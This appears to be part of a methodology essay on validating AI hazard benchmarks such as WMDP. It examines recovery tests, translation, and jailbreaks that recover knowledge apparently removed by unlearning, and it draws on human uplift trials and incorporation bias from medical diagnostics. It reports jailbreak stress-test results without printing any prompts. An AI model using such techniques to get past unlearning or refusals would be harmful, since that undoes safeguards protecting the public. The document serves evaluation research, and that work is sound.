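In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

The developer's own account does not support calling the model low in knowledge, although this case looks like O'Brien and colleagues' experiment on a far larger scale, with a label taken from the training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". Post-training comes after the main run on bulk text, and here consisted largely of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. Moonshot therefore started from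 a finished model, so leaving material out of the later training could not undo what Kimi K3 had already learned.

According to the Reuters report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the "training corpus" and from the reinforcement-learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. If K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3, "training corpus" can cover only the text that Moonshot added afterwards, not everything the model was trained on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also takes the two models to share a base and to differ mainly in post-training.

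The accurate label for K3.1 Pro is therefore "no further hacking material after Kimi K3", which is much weaker than "low knowledge". According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, the company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model can meet that aim and still be good at hacking.

On a valid hacking test, K3.1 Pro should score lower than an otherwise identical model whose later training included the removed material. That result would be weak evidence that the test is valid. A high score for K3.1 Pro would not be evidence against the test, because the training record gives no reason to expect the model to know little about hacking. Breaking into a system also takes considerable ordinary programming skill, so a strong programmer should score fairly high on a valid test.

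A lower score would give only modest support, and even that would depend on how Moonshot decided what to remove. According to Maier, the launch post describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. If Moonshot kept removing material and rerunning the test until the score looked acceptable, the benchmark helped define the group, and the final score partly reflects that repeated selection. A lower score would be much better evidence if Moonshot settled the list of material first and ran the test once.

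To use K3.1 Pro in a validation study, researchers would need to know what Moonshot counted as cyber-related, how much of it the company removed and at which stage, and how an otherwise identical, unfiltered model scored. Few developers publish this information. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result. Outsiders can now download K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and run hacking tests on it, but they cannot recover a list of its training documents from the weights. They therefore have to rely on Moonshot's own description of the training data when they assign the model to a group.

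## Checking group membership by evidence other than the benchmark score

When researchers cannot tell from the training record whether a model has the hazardous knowledge, they can test for it in ways other than the original score. They can train the model a little further, ask the questions differently, or measure what people can do with its help. Any of these tests may show that a model's group label is wrong, but researchers often reuse the benchmark's own questions in them.

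### Recovery tests

If the text used to retrain a model in a recovery test contains the missing answers, the model may relearn them, which was the problem with *EvoMU*'s version of the test. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that can't be inferred from one another. In one experiment, they trained a model to forget the years of nearly 800 twentieth-century events, retrained it on four fifths of the events and tested it on the rest. A model that gets the remaining years right must have retained them, because it couldn't have learned them from the retraining.

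They ran the same test on MMLU questions and on a reduced version of WMDP. They removed some WMDP questions because some rest on the same piece of information and others test a skill, which is hard to divide into unrelated parts. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, the one from the WMDP paper. With each method, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy, provided that unlearning had left general ability mostly intact. The unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released also regained most of what it had lost.

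The 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, with no correction for guessing. If the original scored 65%, a model that guessed every answer would score 25%, which would count as 38% recovery. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which were trained without most of the relevant documents, scored about 40% on WMDP biology, which would count as 62% recovery. The reported 88% would correspond to a score of 57%, well above both. Deeb and Roger reported the best result from several training settings, so the 88% may be slightly too high.

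They also tried the recovery test on models whose knowledge they had controlled. They invented names and birth years, which no model could know without being taught. A model that had never seen the list reached at most 31.2% on the held-back birth years after training on the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They then built a model that had the knowledge but concealed it. They taught it the birth years by adjusting only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them. It scored 35% on the suppressed birth years, and retraining quickly raised that to 83%.

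Deeb and Roger's known-groups validation is not circular, because they knew from how each model was built whether it had the knowledge. This is like testing a detector with a signal of known size. They caution that the concealment they engineered may differ from what ordinary unlearning does.

A strong recovery therefore refutes the label "ignorant" and also counts against the benchmark. In the earlier worked example, a drop in score left a 5% probability that the benchmark was valid and the knowledge remained, and a 25% probability that the benchmark was invalid and the knowledge remained. If a recovery test then shows that the knowledge remained, only those two cases are possible, and the probability that the benchmark is valid falls from 50% to about 17%. The benchmark might still measure knowledge well in models that have not undergone unlearning. Cronbach and Meehl argued that validity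 belongs to an inference, and the doubtful inference here is from an unlearned model's low score to its ignorance.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, got an even clearer recovery using text unrelated to the hazard. After further training on ordinary web pages, two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B scored 66.2% and 65.7% on WMDP biology, against 66.3% for the original. Li and colleagues had released the version that scored 65.7%. General web text could hardly have taught a model that much virology, so the model must have retained nearly all of its original knowledge. The result also makes it more likely that Li and colleagues' Mistral-7B had retained its knowledge of hacking, whichever text they used to retrain it.

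Failure to recover is much harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that each hidden fact might sit in a different part of the model's network, so exposing some facts would not expose the rest. On the invented birthdays, two of their three methods gave a recovery rate below 35%, which is roughly the rate expected from a model that really lacked the facts, if the original model knew nearly all the answers. But the models had learned those birthdays in a short round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such learning is superficial and easy to undo. Success at removing facts of that kind is therefore weak evidence about removing virology knowledge that a model learned over its whole training.

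Damage can also prevent recovery. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same retraining on many unlearned versions of four models. Sixteen versions gained more than 5 percentage points, and unlearning had altered 14 of those without badly damaging them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three versions whose general ability had collapsed gained at most 1.2 points. Anyone who looked only at recovery would have concluded that these three versions lacked the tested knowledge entirely.

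*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* also describes a case in which retraining partly repaired a collapsed model without specifically restoring the targeted knowledge. A higher score after such a repair does not show that the model kept that knowledge, because it might reach 40% on WMDP biology by using general knowledge and cues in the answer options, as the filtered models presumably did. Only a score well above that level is good evidence that the specialised knowledge survived.

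Some newer methods do withstand retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to Llama-3.1-8B. With one method based on RMU, accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose from 28.0% to 50.5%. With a newer method, accuracy on biology questions rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%, and the model still scored 64.5% on MMLU, so a general collapse can't explain the result. This is about the best case so far for calling an unlearned model low in knowledge. However, the researchers designed the method to resist this kind of retraining, much as others tune their methods to lower the WMDP score, and a different check might still find the knowledge. (O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also resisted retraining far better than unlearned ones, but there the training record gives a separate reason to expect it.)

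All of these results on hazardous topics still come from WMDP's questions. If a model can answer the questions again after training that did not teach the answers, it already had the answers, which is enough to show that the label was wrong. This is not evidence that the answers are dangerous to know, since Deeb and Roger found the same pattern with the dates of historical events.

### Different questions and formats

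Unlike retraining, changing the question requires neither access to a model's weights nor a developer who allows fine-tuning. Doshi and Stickland gave unlearned models the same multiple-choice questions in other wordings, in translation, or after five solved examples from an unrelated school subject. They tested two unlearning methods, RMU and the older LLMU, which trains a model away from the forget-set text.

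One version of Llama-3-8B, unlearned with LLMU, scored 3.0% on WMDP biology in English and 37.4% when the questions were in Hindi. The English score is far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions because Doshi and Stickland let the model write its answer and counted a missing answer as wrong. In English, 59.4% of the answers it gave were correct, so it answered only about 5% of the questions. In Hindi, it answered about 77% of the questions and got 48.6% of those right. Translation made the model answer more often but, if anything, less accurately.

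The original 3% score therefore did not indicate ignorance. Doshi and Stickland looked for versions that scored below 20% while keeping reasonable general ability. An ignorant model that answered every question would score about 25%, so a cutoff of 20% selects models that fail to answer. This circular group definition is unusually unhelpful because it would exclude most models that were really ignorant.

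On this evidence, the LLMU version should not be in the low-knowledge group, since nearly half of its answers in Hindi were correct. The evidence for removing the RMU version of Zephyr-7B is much weaker. Its score doubled from 14.6% to 29.3% in Hindi, but again because it answered more often. Only 32.1% of its Hindi answers were correct, a lower share than the filtered models got on the standard test.

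Open-ended questions remove the help a model gets from seeing the answer options. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first appeared in October 2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each version of the model wrote answers to WMDP biology questions, and a second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The original model succeeded on 70% of the questions. The unlearned versions ranged from 0% to 38%, and two other judges ranked the versions in much the same order.

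The versions unlearned with RMU and with negative preference optimisation scored 27% and 28% on multiple choice, which would put them in the same group. Their written answers were correct 16% and 2% of the time. Fan and colleagues found that negative preference optimisation had disrupted the model's writing, and a model in that state will do badly on an open question whatever it knows. Its lower written score is therefore not good evidence that more knowledge was removed. In their example, the model's answer is one meaningless string, repeated. They also looked at how strongly each model favoured the letters A to D. RMU had mostly changed the order of preference, whereas negative preference optimisation had made the model favour all four letters less.

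Only the version unlearned with ELM, which trains a model to respond as a novice would, clearly changes group. It still gave correct written answers to 38% of the questions, more than half the original model's rate. The RMU version answered 16% correctly, which suggests that some knowledge survived, but Fan and colleagues had no filtered model for comparison, so we can't tell how many of these questions a model could answer from ordinary biology. In the published example, the original model's written answer begins with the letter B, so it could probably still see the options, which would make the check less open-ended than it sounds.

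*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027), released in August 2026, introduces the most systematic of these checks, WMDP++. It adds two measurements to the standard score. The first is the highest accuracy a model reaches on the WMDP questions across several jailbreaks, which are prompts built to draw out what a model would otherwise withhold. The second is accuracy on 100 safe questions per subject that are close to the hazardous ones. The table gives the paper's biology results for Llama-3-8B, in percent.

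| Version | WMDP, standard | WMDP, strongest jailbreak | Safe nearby questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1 | Not tested | 100 | 60.1 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 | 40.2 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 | 53.9 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 | 49.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 | 37.1 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 38 | 53.8 |

Judged by the standard score alone, the RMU and SimNPO versions would belong in the same group. Under the strongest jailbreak, the versions unlearned with SimNPO, negative preference optimisation and OrthoGrad each regained most of their lost accuracy, and the ELM version regained a little under half. A team that had used all five versions as its ignorant group would have to remove all except the RMU version.

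Diamant and colleagues credit the RMU version with robust erasure, but its other scores make that doubtful. It lost 20 points on MMLU and did no better than guessing on safe biology questions that the original model answered perfectly. In their cybersecurity experiment, the RMU version of the same model resisted every jailbreak, but it scored 23.0% on MMLU, which is about what guessing would give. Its lack of hacking knowledge was therefore part of a general loss of knowledge.

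The safe questions also have weaknesses. A language model wrote them in the style of WMDP and on its topics, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. The original model's perfect score suggests that the biology set is easy. But a model that had lost only hazardous knowledge should still get most easy questions right, so the fall to 26% is stronger evidence that the model lost more than that.

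Placing solved examples before the question changed one model's label. Zephyr-7B unlearned with ELM scored 26.6% on WMDP biology without examples and 55.8% after examples from ordinary biology tests. On the safe questions, its score rose from 28% to 93% after examples of the same kind. Most of the other versions got worse with examples, and many scored exactly 25 out of 100 on the safe questions. A model would get that score by giving the same letter every time if the correct answers were spread evenly, and forgetting some virology would not explain that behavior.

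Between them, these researchers have put the Zephyr-7B model released by Li and colleagues through most of the available checks.

| Condition | Score on WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning, standard scoring (Li and colleagues) | 65.5% |
| After unlearning, standard scoring (Li and colleagues) | 29.3% |
| Model must write an answer (Doshi and Stickland) | 14.6% |
| Best result from rewording, translation or solved examples (Doshi and Stickland) | 29.3% |
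| Strongest jailbreak (Diamant and colleagues) | 36.4% |
| After further training on ordinary web text (Doshi and Stickland) | 65.7% |

A researcher who stopped testing after the jailbreaks would have kept this model in the low-knowledge group with some confidence. Retraining on web text shows that it doesn't belong there, and the earlier failures to find the knowledge are only weak evidence to the contrary. This is awkward for the WMDP paper, because its Zephyr-7B scored low on both the public questions and the 122 withheld ones while still holding the knowledge they were supposed to measure.

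### Outcomes outside question answering

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of refusals, distinguishes what a model knows, what it can do on research tasks, what it refuses to answer, and how much it changes what people achieve. A model may rank high on one of these and low on another. For example, it can know a great deal and still be of little use to an attacker. For a benchmark meant to warn of help to attackers, the change in what people achieve would be the most relevant criterion, and it does not involve the benchmark's questions.

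*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks, which included keeping human cells alive and producing a harmless virus, together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

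The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Using a model they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

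This result doesn't justify labeling the models harmless. The interval for the main outcome includes both a large reduction in success and a rise of more than two and a half times. The researchers planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the actual rates were so low that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also well over a year old.

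The result doesn't justify labeling the models dangerous either, so it supplies no clear high group for validating a benchmark. The trial also couldn't have sorted individual models, because participants could switch freely among models from three companies, and two new ones became available during the trial. Every participant in the AI group had access to strong models. Hong and colleagues had picked the models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, so even a large benefit would have shown only that a set of high scorers was useful. To provide a criterion for known-groups validation, the trial would have needed another group of participants working with a low-scoring model.

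A benchmark could measure a model's knowledge correctly and still fail to predict what a beginner does with it. The trial found no clear benefit from models with high benchmark scores, but it measured people and models in combination. Many participants may have failed to get good help from models that could have given it. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues think that benchmarks may overstate practical use, partly because experts write the questions in technical language that novices would not know how to use.

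Results on computer-based tasks have been very different. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of biosecurity tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That result would supply a high group of sorts. But accuracy on computer tasks is much closer to a benchmark score than results with live cells are, so agreement between the two would be less surprising and less informative.

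Reflection ran a smaller trial before releasing its Beam model. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, without knowing which model they were using. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and nobody tested any plan in a laboratory. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

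Almost all of that difference comes from one person. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, so both groups had a median of zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's mean would have been about 1.1. If the groups were labelled from their means, with Kimi K3 "high" and Beam "low", that one participant's score would determine which benchmarks looked valid. A test of general molecular biology would look valid because Kimi K3 outscored Beam on it by about 11 points, while two tests of virology and pathogens would look invalid because Beam was slightly ahead on them.

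Refusals make the comparison even harder. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests in the BioTIER benchmark, and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. A poor plan might therefore reflect a model's unwillingness to help and be weak evidence of what it knows. Reflection acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, but concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because no group worked without a model.

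Researchers can also use existing laboratory measurements. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models, in 30 scenarios, to propose small changes to a protein that would increase some harmful property. They then looked up each proposal among 187,695 laboratory measurements from earlier experiments, which they had kept hidden from the models. Without specialised tools, 21.4% of the proposals fell in the most hazardous tenth of the measured changes, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. With tools, the share was 23.5%.

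Using these measurements as the criterion has an advantage over using more questions, because no question writer decided which proposals were correct and the measurements could easily have contradicted a model's reputation. They could reasonably be used to label one model as better than another at this sort of protein design, but not at helping to cause mass harm, since a change that scores high in a laboratory assay is a long way from a weapon. The measurements also come from public datasets, which the models may have encountered in training. For about 16% of the proposals made with tools, no measurement existed, so Wang and colleagues used a computed estimate.

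Ability was reported separately from willingness. Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of its 90 attempts. On the other three, it averaged about three quarters of a standard deviation above the typical measured change, which is a good result. Counting each refusal as zero would lower its overall score to about 0.03, and sorting models by that score would put a capable model in the low group.

The study provides no genuine low group, because even without tools every model did better than the average measured change. Its ranking could test whether a benchmark orders strong models correctly, if the benchmark's scores still differ among them. To test whether a low score indicates ignorance, the researchers would have to add models that lack the knowledge for a documented reason. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are the obvious candidates, but at 6.9 billion parameters they might fail at protein design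 whatever their training data included. Their failure would be evidence of missing knowledge only if their unfiltered counterpart succeeded at the same task.

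## How independent a criterion has to be

Few of the criteria described so far are completely separate from the benchmark. Recovery tests often reuse its questions, O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from its source papers, and Hong and colleagues chose the models for their laboratory trial partly by biology benchmark scores. None of these is as bad as labeling a model ignorant because its score fell, which guarantees that the groups will differ. But each makes the label depend a little on benchmarks, which may or may not matter.

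### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers have for decades studied incorporation bias, which arises when a test's result forms part of the diagnosis used to judge the test. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a review of research on how police assess drivers for drugs, gives the example of a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. The surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it will seem to predict surgery better than it does. All three studies in the review had a more extreme version of this flaw, because one sobriety test served as both the test and the standard for impairment.

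Researchers sometimes have to use a criterion that isn't independent. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for faulty brain shunts that used the neurosurgeons' decision to operate as the standard, although the neurosurgeons had seen the scans. The review considers this reasonable because no independent standard existed, but warns that the study probably overstated the scans' accuracy.

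*When Diagnosis Meets Reality* (Ayashi, Muyidi and colleagues, 2026), a malaria study, shows how large the effect can be. It compared routine microscopy at Saudi hospitals with a later genetic test of the same 106 blood samples. Of these, 98 had tested positive by microscopy. The genetic test confirmed 79 of them and found two infections that microscopy had missed. Only six of the 25 samples that were negative on the genetic test had also been negative by microscopy, so microscopy's specificity (the share of uninfected people it correctly clears) was 24%.

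As a secondary check, the researchers counted a patient as infected if either microscopy or the genetic test was positive. By that standard, 100 patients were infected and six were not, and microscopy was negative for all six. Its specificity had to be 100%, because every positive slide counted as an infection. The 24% specificity against the genetic test alone may be too low, since the samples had spent months in storage and the genetic test may have missed some real infections, but the combined standard cannot help to determine whether it is.

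Most incorporation is less complete. In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) estimated how much incorporation and several other design flaws each changed the reported accuracy of medical tests. They used 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses and measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. In the 24 studies with incorporation, this ratio was on average 1.4 times as high as in the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8.

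Inflation by a factor of 1.4 is fairly small. A test that correctly classifies 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Multiplying this by 1.4 would make the test look about 83% accurate in each group. The ends of the interval correspond to 77% and 87%, a range that includes the true 80%, so the result is compatible with no inflation. Rutjes and colleagues caution that a flaw without a significant average effect may still matter in a particular study, as it does in the malaria example.

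Later work has not measured the effect precisely. Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues (2024), in *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, looked at tests for blood clots and related disorders. Studies whose reference standard was doubtful for any reason had a diagnostic odds ratio 1.22 times as high as the rest (95% interval 0.62 to 2.41). They note that measuring such a bias directly would take many studies of the same test with different designs. Hazard benchmarks have far too few validation studies for that, so the bias has to be calculated instead.

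Rutjes and colleagues' largest estimate was for a flaw unrelated to independence, comparing severe cases with healthy people. The five studies that did this had diagnostic odds ratios an estimated 4.9 times as high as studies that did not, although the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. Known-groups validation often uses this design. A benchmark that separates professors of virology from people who never studied biology may still fail to separate a competent student from a dangerous one, even if the criterion is fully independent.

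### When the label is partly made of the score

Suppose a panel of specialists rates how dangerous a set of models is. The panel forms its own opinion by working with each model, but its members have also seen the benchmark scores and give them some weight. The rating is then a mixture, L = wS + (1 − w)C, where S is the benchmark score, C is the panel's own opinion and w is the weight on the score. Both S and C are on a scale with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. This ρ is what a validation study should report. If it reports the correlation between the score and the mixed rating instead, it gets

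corr(S, L) = [w + (1 − w)ρ] / √[w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ].

The numerator is the covariance of the score with the rating. The score contributes w because it correlates perfectly with itself, and the panel's opinion contributes (1 − w)ρ. The denominator is the standard deviation of the rating.

| Weight on the score (w) | Reported correlation if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
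| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a true correlation of 0.3, the score accounts for 9% of the variation in the panel's opinion. Giving the score a quarter of the weight in the criterion raises the reported correlation to 0.55, or 31% of the variation. That would exceed the 25% threshold that Vaccaro, Song and colleagues suggested for proxy tasks, although the benchmark has not improved.

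The worst benchmarks gain the most. When the score has half the weight, a benchmark unrelated to the panel's opinion reaches 0.71 and a good one reaches 0.89, so a reader who saw only the reported figures would have trouble telling them apart.

The same inflation appears when researchers split the ratings into a "dangerous" top half and a "safe" bottom half. If scores and ratings are normally distributed, the average scores of the two groups will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations times the reported correlation. For a true correlation of 0.3, the gap is 0.48 standard deviations when the score has no weight in the ratings, 0.88 when it has a quarter of the weight, and 1.29 when it has half. At full weight the gap is 1.6, the same as when random scores were used to define the groups.

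If the weight is known, the formula can also be used to calculate the true correlation from the reported one. For equal weights it simplifies to ρ = 2r² − 1, where r is the reported correlation and ρ is the true one. A reported correlation of 0.8 then means a true correlation of only 0.28, and anything below 0.71 means that the panel's own opinion correlated negatively with the score. In practice nobody knows how much weight a specialist gave to a score they saw, so it is much easier to hide the scores until the panel has finished.

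### Faults that the test and the criterion share

Keeping the score out of the label makes w zero, but the correlation that remains can still mislead. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* works through an example in which neither test's result goes into the other. Of every 100 people with typhoid, an older test detects 50 and a new one detects 80. If their errors are unrelated, the new test will detect 40 of the older test's 50 cases, and researchers who use the older test as their standard will correctly find a sensitivity of 80%. But if the two results are correlated at 0.4 among people with typhoid, perhaps because both tests miss mild infections, the new test will detect 48 of the 50, and its sensitivity will appear to be 96%.

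*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the general rule that correlated errors make a test look better than it is, while independent errors make it look worse. A modest gap between groups defined by a crude but unrelated criterion may therefore be better evidence than a large gap between groups defined by one resembling the test.

Exam skill is an obvious source of error for a hazard benchmark and its criterion to share. Suppose a benchmark and a second quiz each correlate at 0.3 with hazardous knowledge and at 0.7 with skill at multiple-choice questions. If the knowledge and the skill are unrelated, and the two tests have nothing else in common, the tests will correlate with each other at 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58. Of that, 0.49 comes from exam skill and only 0.09 from hazardous knowledge. Using the quiz as the criterion would therefore produce a respectable correlation that mostly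 reflects exam skill.

### Tracing what a criterion shares with the test

Researchers can find such connections by tracing a group label back to its sources. They list everything that helped decide which group a model or person was put in, then what each of those things came from, and stop when they reach something that exists independently of the test, such as a university degree or a laboratory measurement. At each step they ask whether the criterion and the test share scores, questions, source documents, authors, format or grader.

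Shared scores are the most serious overlap between a criterion and a test because they put the test result directly into the group label. If the two share questions, a bad question distorts both results. If they share source documents, they cover the same literature, whether or not it is dangerous. If the same people wrote both, they reflect the same idea of what counts as hazardous. If the format is the same, the same exam skills raise both scores. A shared grader, whether a person, a language model or a rule for reading off the most probable letter, repeats its mistakes in both.

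The table applies these questions to the main criteria for hazard benchmarks. The first five rows concern WMDP, and the others could be used for any biology benchmark.

| Criterion | What it shares with the test | What could mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Low score after unlearning | Everything | Any fault in the test |
| Accuracy on the 122 withheld questions | Authors, format, grader and probably source documents | A model that fails at multiple-choice questions about viruses |
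| Score after retraining on unrelated text | Everything, except that researchers take the score again later | Questions that are not about anything dangerous |
| Written answers to the benchmark's questions | Questions, source documents and authors | A model that goes wrong whenever the topic comes up |
| Training record of a filtered model | Source documents, through the blocklist and classifier | A literature that has little to do with attacks |
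| Experts' degrees and work history | Nothing, if question writers stay out of the group | General scientific training and practice at exams |
| Novices' results in a laboratory | Scores, if researchers use them to choose the models | General ability that helps with any task |
| Laboratory measurements of proteins | Nothing obvious | Public data that a model saw in training |

Retraining produced some of the best evidence against the label "ignorant", even though it looks almost as bad as the original score in this table. Shared faults push a criterion and a test towards agreement, so the shared questions cannot explain a disagreement, such as when an unlearned model regained its score after training on ordinary web pages. A dependent criterion can therefore provide good evidence that a label is wrong, even though it is poor at showing that a label is right.

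How independent a criterion is also depends on which test is being validated. In a study of sepsis, *Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables*, a panel of physicians made the reference diagnoses after seeing many of the patients' measurements but not the results of two tests. Their diagnoses were therefore independent of those two tests but partly dependent on the other measurements under study. The researchers then removed measurements from their prediction model to see how much its accuracy depended on each. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are connected to WMDP in a way that they would not be to a benchmark written from other sources by people who had never seen WMDP.

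A criterion needs more than independence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for infected tooth roots on X-rays, distinguishes independence from accuracy and from construct validity, which here means that the label names the condition the system is supposed to detect. A blinded reading of a three-dimensional scan is independent of the ordinary X-ray, but it misses about a tenth of the disease that shows up in tissue. Conversely, an expert's labels on the same X-ray are adequate for claiming that the AI finds what experts can see there, but not for claiming that it detects disease. The same limit applies to a recovery test that reuses WMDP's questions.

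### The regress objection

A sceptic could object that if a benchmark needs an outside criterion, that criterion needs validating too, and so does whatever validates it. For example, virologists may not be dangerous, filters miss documents, and a laboratory task with a harmless virus is itself a proxy.

Cronbach and Meehl knew the objection and wrote of the "infinite frustration" of relating every criterion to some more ultimate standard. They thought the mistake was treating the criterion as the standard for judging the test. In one of their examples, an investigator wants to know whether the way patients copy a pattern of dots reveals "compulsive rigidity", and compares it with psychiatrists' ratings. When asked why a relaxed patient received a high rating, the psychiatrist mentions that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Copying the dots may be just as good a sample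 of rigidity as straightening the blotter. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings tend to agree, the proper conclusion is that they have some common factor, and none of them has to be the standard for the rest.

Psychologists may even come to trust a test more than the criterion first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that psychologists originally valued Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look for an explanation in the child's personality or the teachers' judgement before they blamed the test. This example is less reassuring than their thermometer, because their brief account mentions no independent evidence comparable to the regular melting points. A profession can also come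 to trust a test over its critics simply because it has used the test for a long time.

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang examined the case of the thermometer much more closely in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early instruments could show only that one thing was warmer than another. Investigators used them to look for events that always happen at the same temperature, and these fixed points made numbered scales possible. The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary more than they had assumed, so they had to specify the conditions more carefully. In what Chang calls epistemic iteration, people start from a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

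No one at any stage had a correct thermometer to compare others with, so in the nineteenth century the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely, so he preferred air. This kind of check can expose a bad instrument without an outside standard, although instruments that pass might all be wrong in the same way. A model's knowledge of viruses should not depend on whether the questions are in English or Hindi, but some unlearned models fail this equivalent check on WMDP.

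Benchmarks have had little of this gradual correction. Because so few validated benchmarks could serve as a standard, Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks with one another in a September 2026 study. They set aside eight that barely separated the models or whose rankings were sensitive to the answer format. For the remaining 48, they asked whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks on different subjects.

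Comparing a benchmark's model rankings with those from other benchmarks can reveal problems without a trusted standard. On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, rankings by accuracy resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. This may be because a model can get the questions wrong through either stereotyping or poor reasoning. For example, one question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might choose John for either reason.

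The same study also shows that benchmarks can agree because their answers are graded in a similar way. Desai and colleagues estimated how well two features predicted agreement between a pair of benchmarks: whether they had the same subject, and whether both or neither used a language model to grade answers. The coefficient was 0.53 for grading and −0.06 for subject, so a shared subject added nothing. When they distinguished three formats instead of two, a shared subject did help, but only about half as much as a shared format (0.14 against 0.28). Adding more benchmarks with the same kind of grader would have produced more agreement, but that agreement would have been doubtful evidence of validity.

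The regress objection holds for criteria that share a fault, but not for criteria whose faults are unrelated. Suppose that each criterion would separate the groups with probability 0.9 if the benchmark were valid and 0.5 if it were not, and that the benchmark starts with an even chance of being valid. One success raises that chance to 64%. If three criteria have unrelated faults, three successes raise it to 85%, even though none of the criteria is very good. But if all three have the same fault and so succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 64%, however many such criteria are added.

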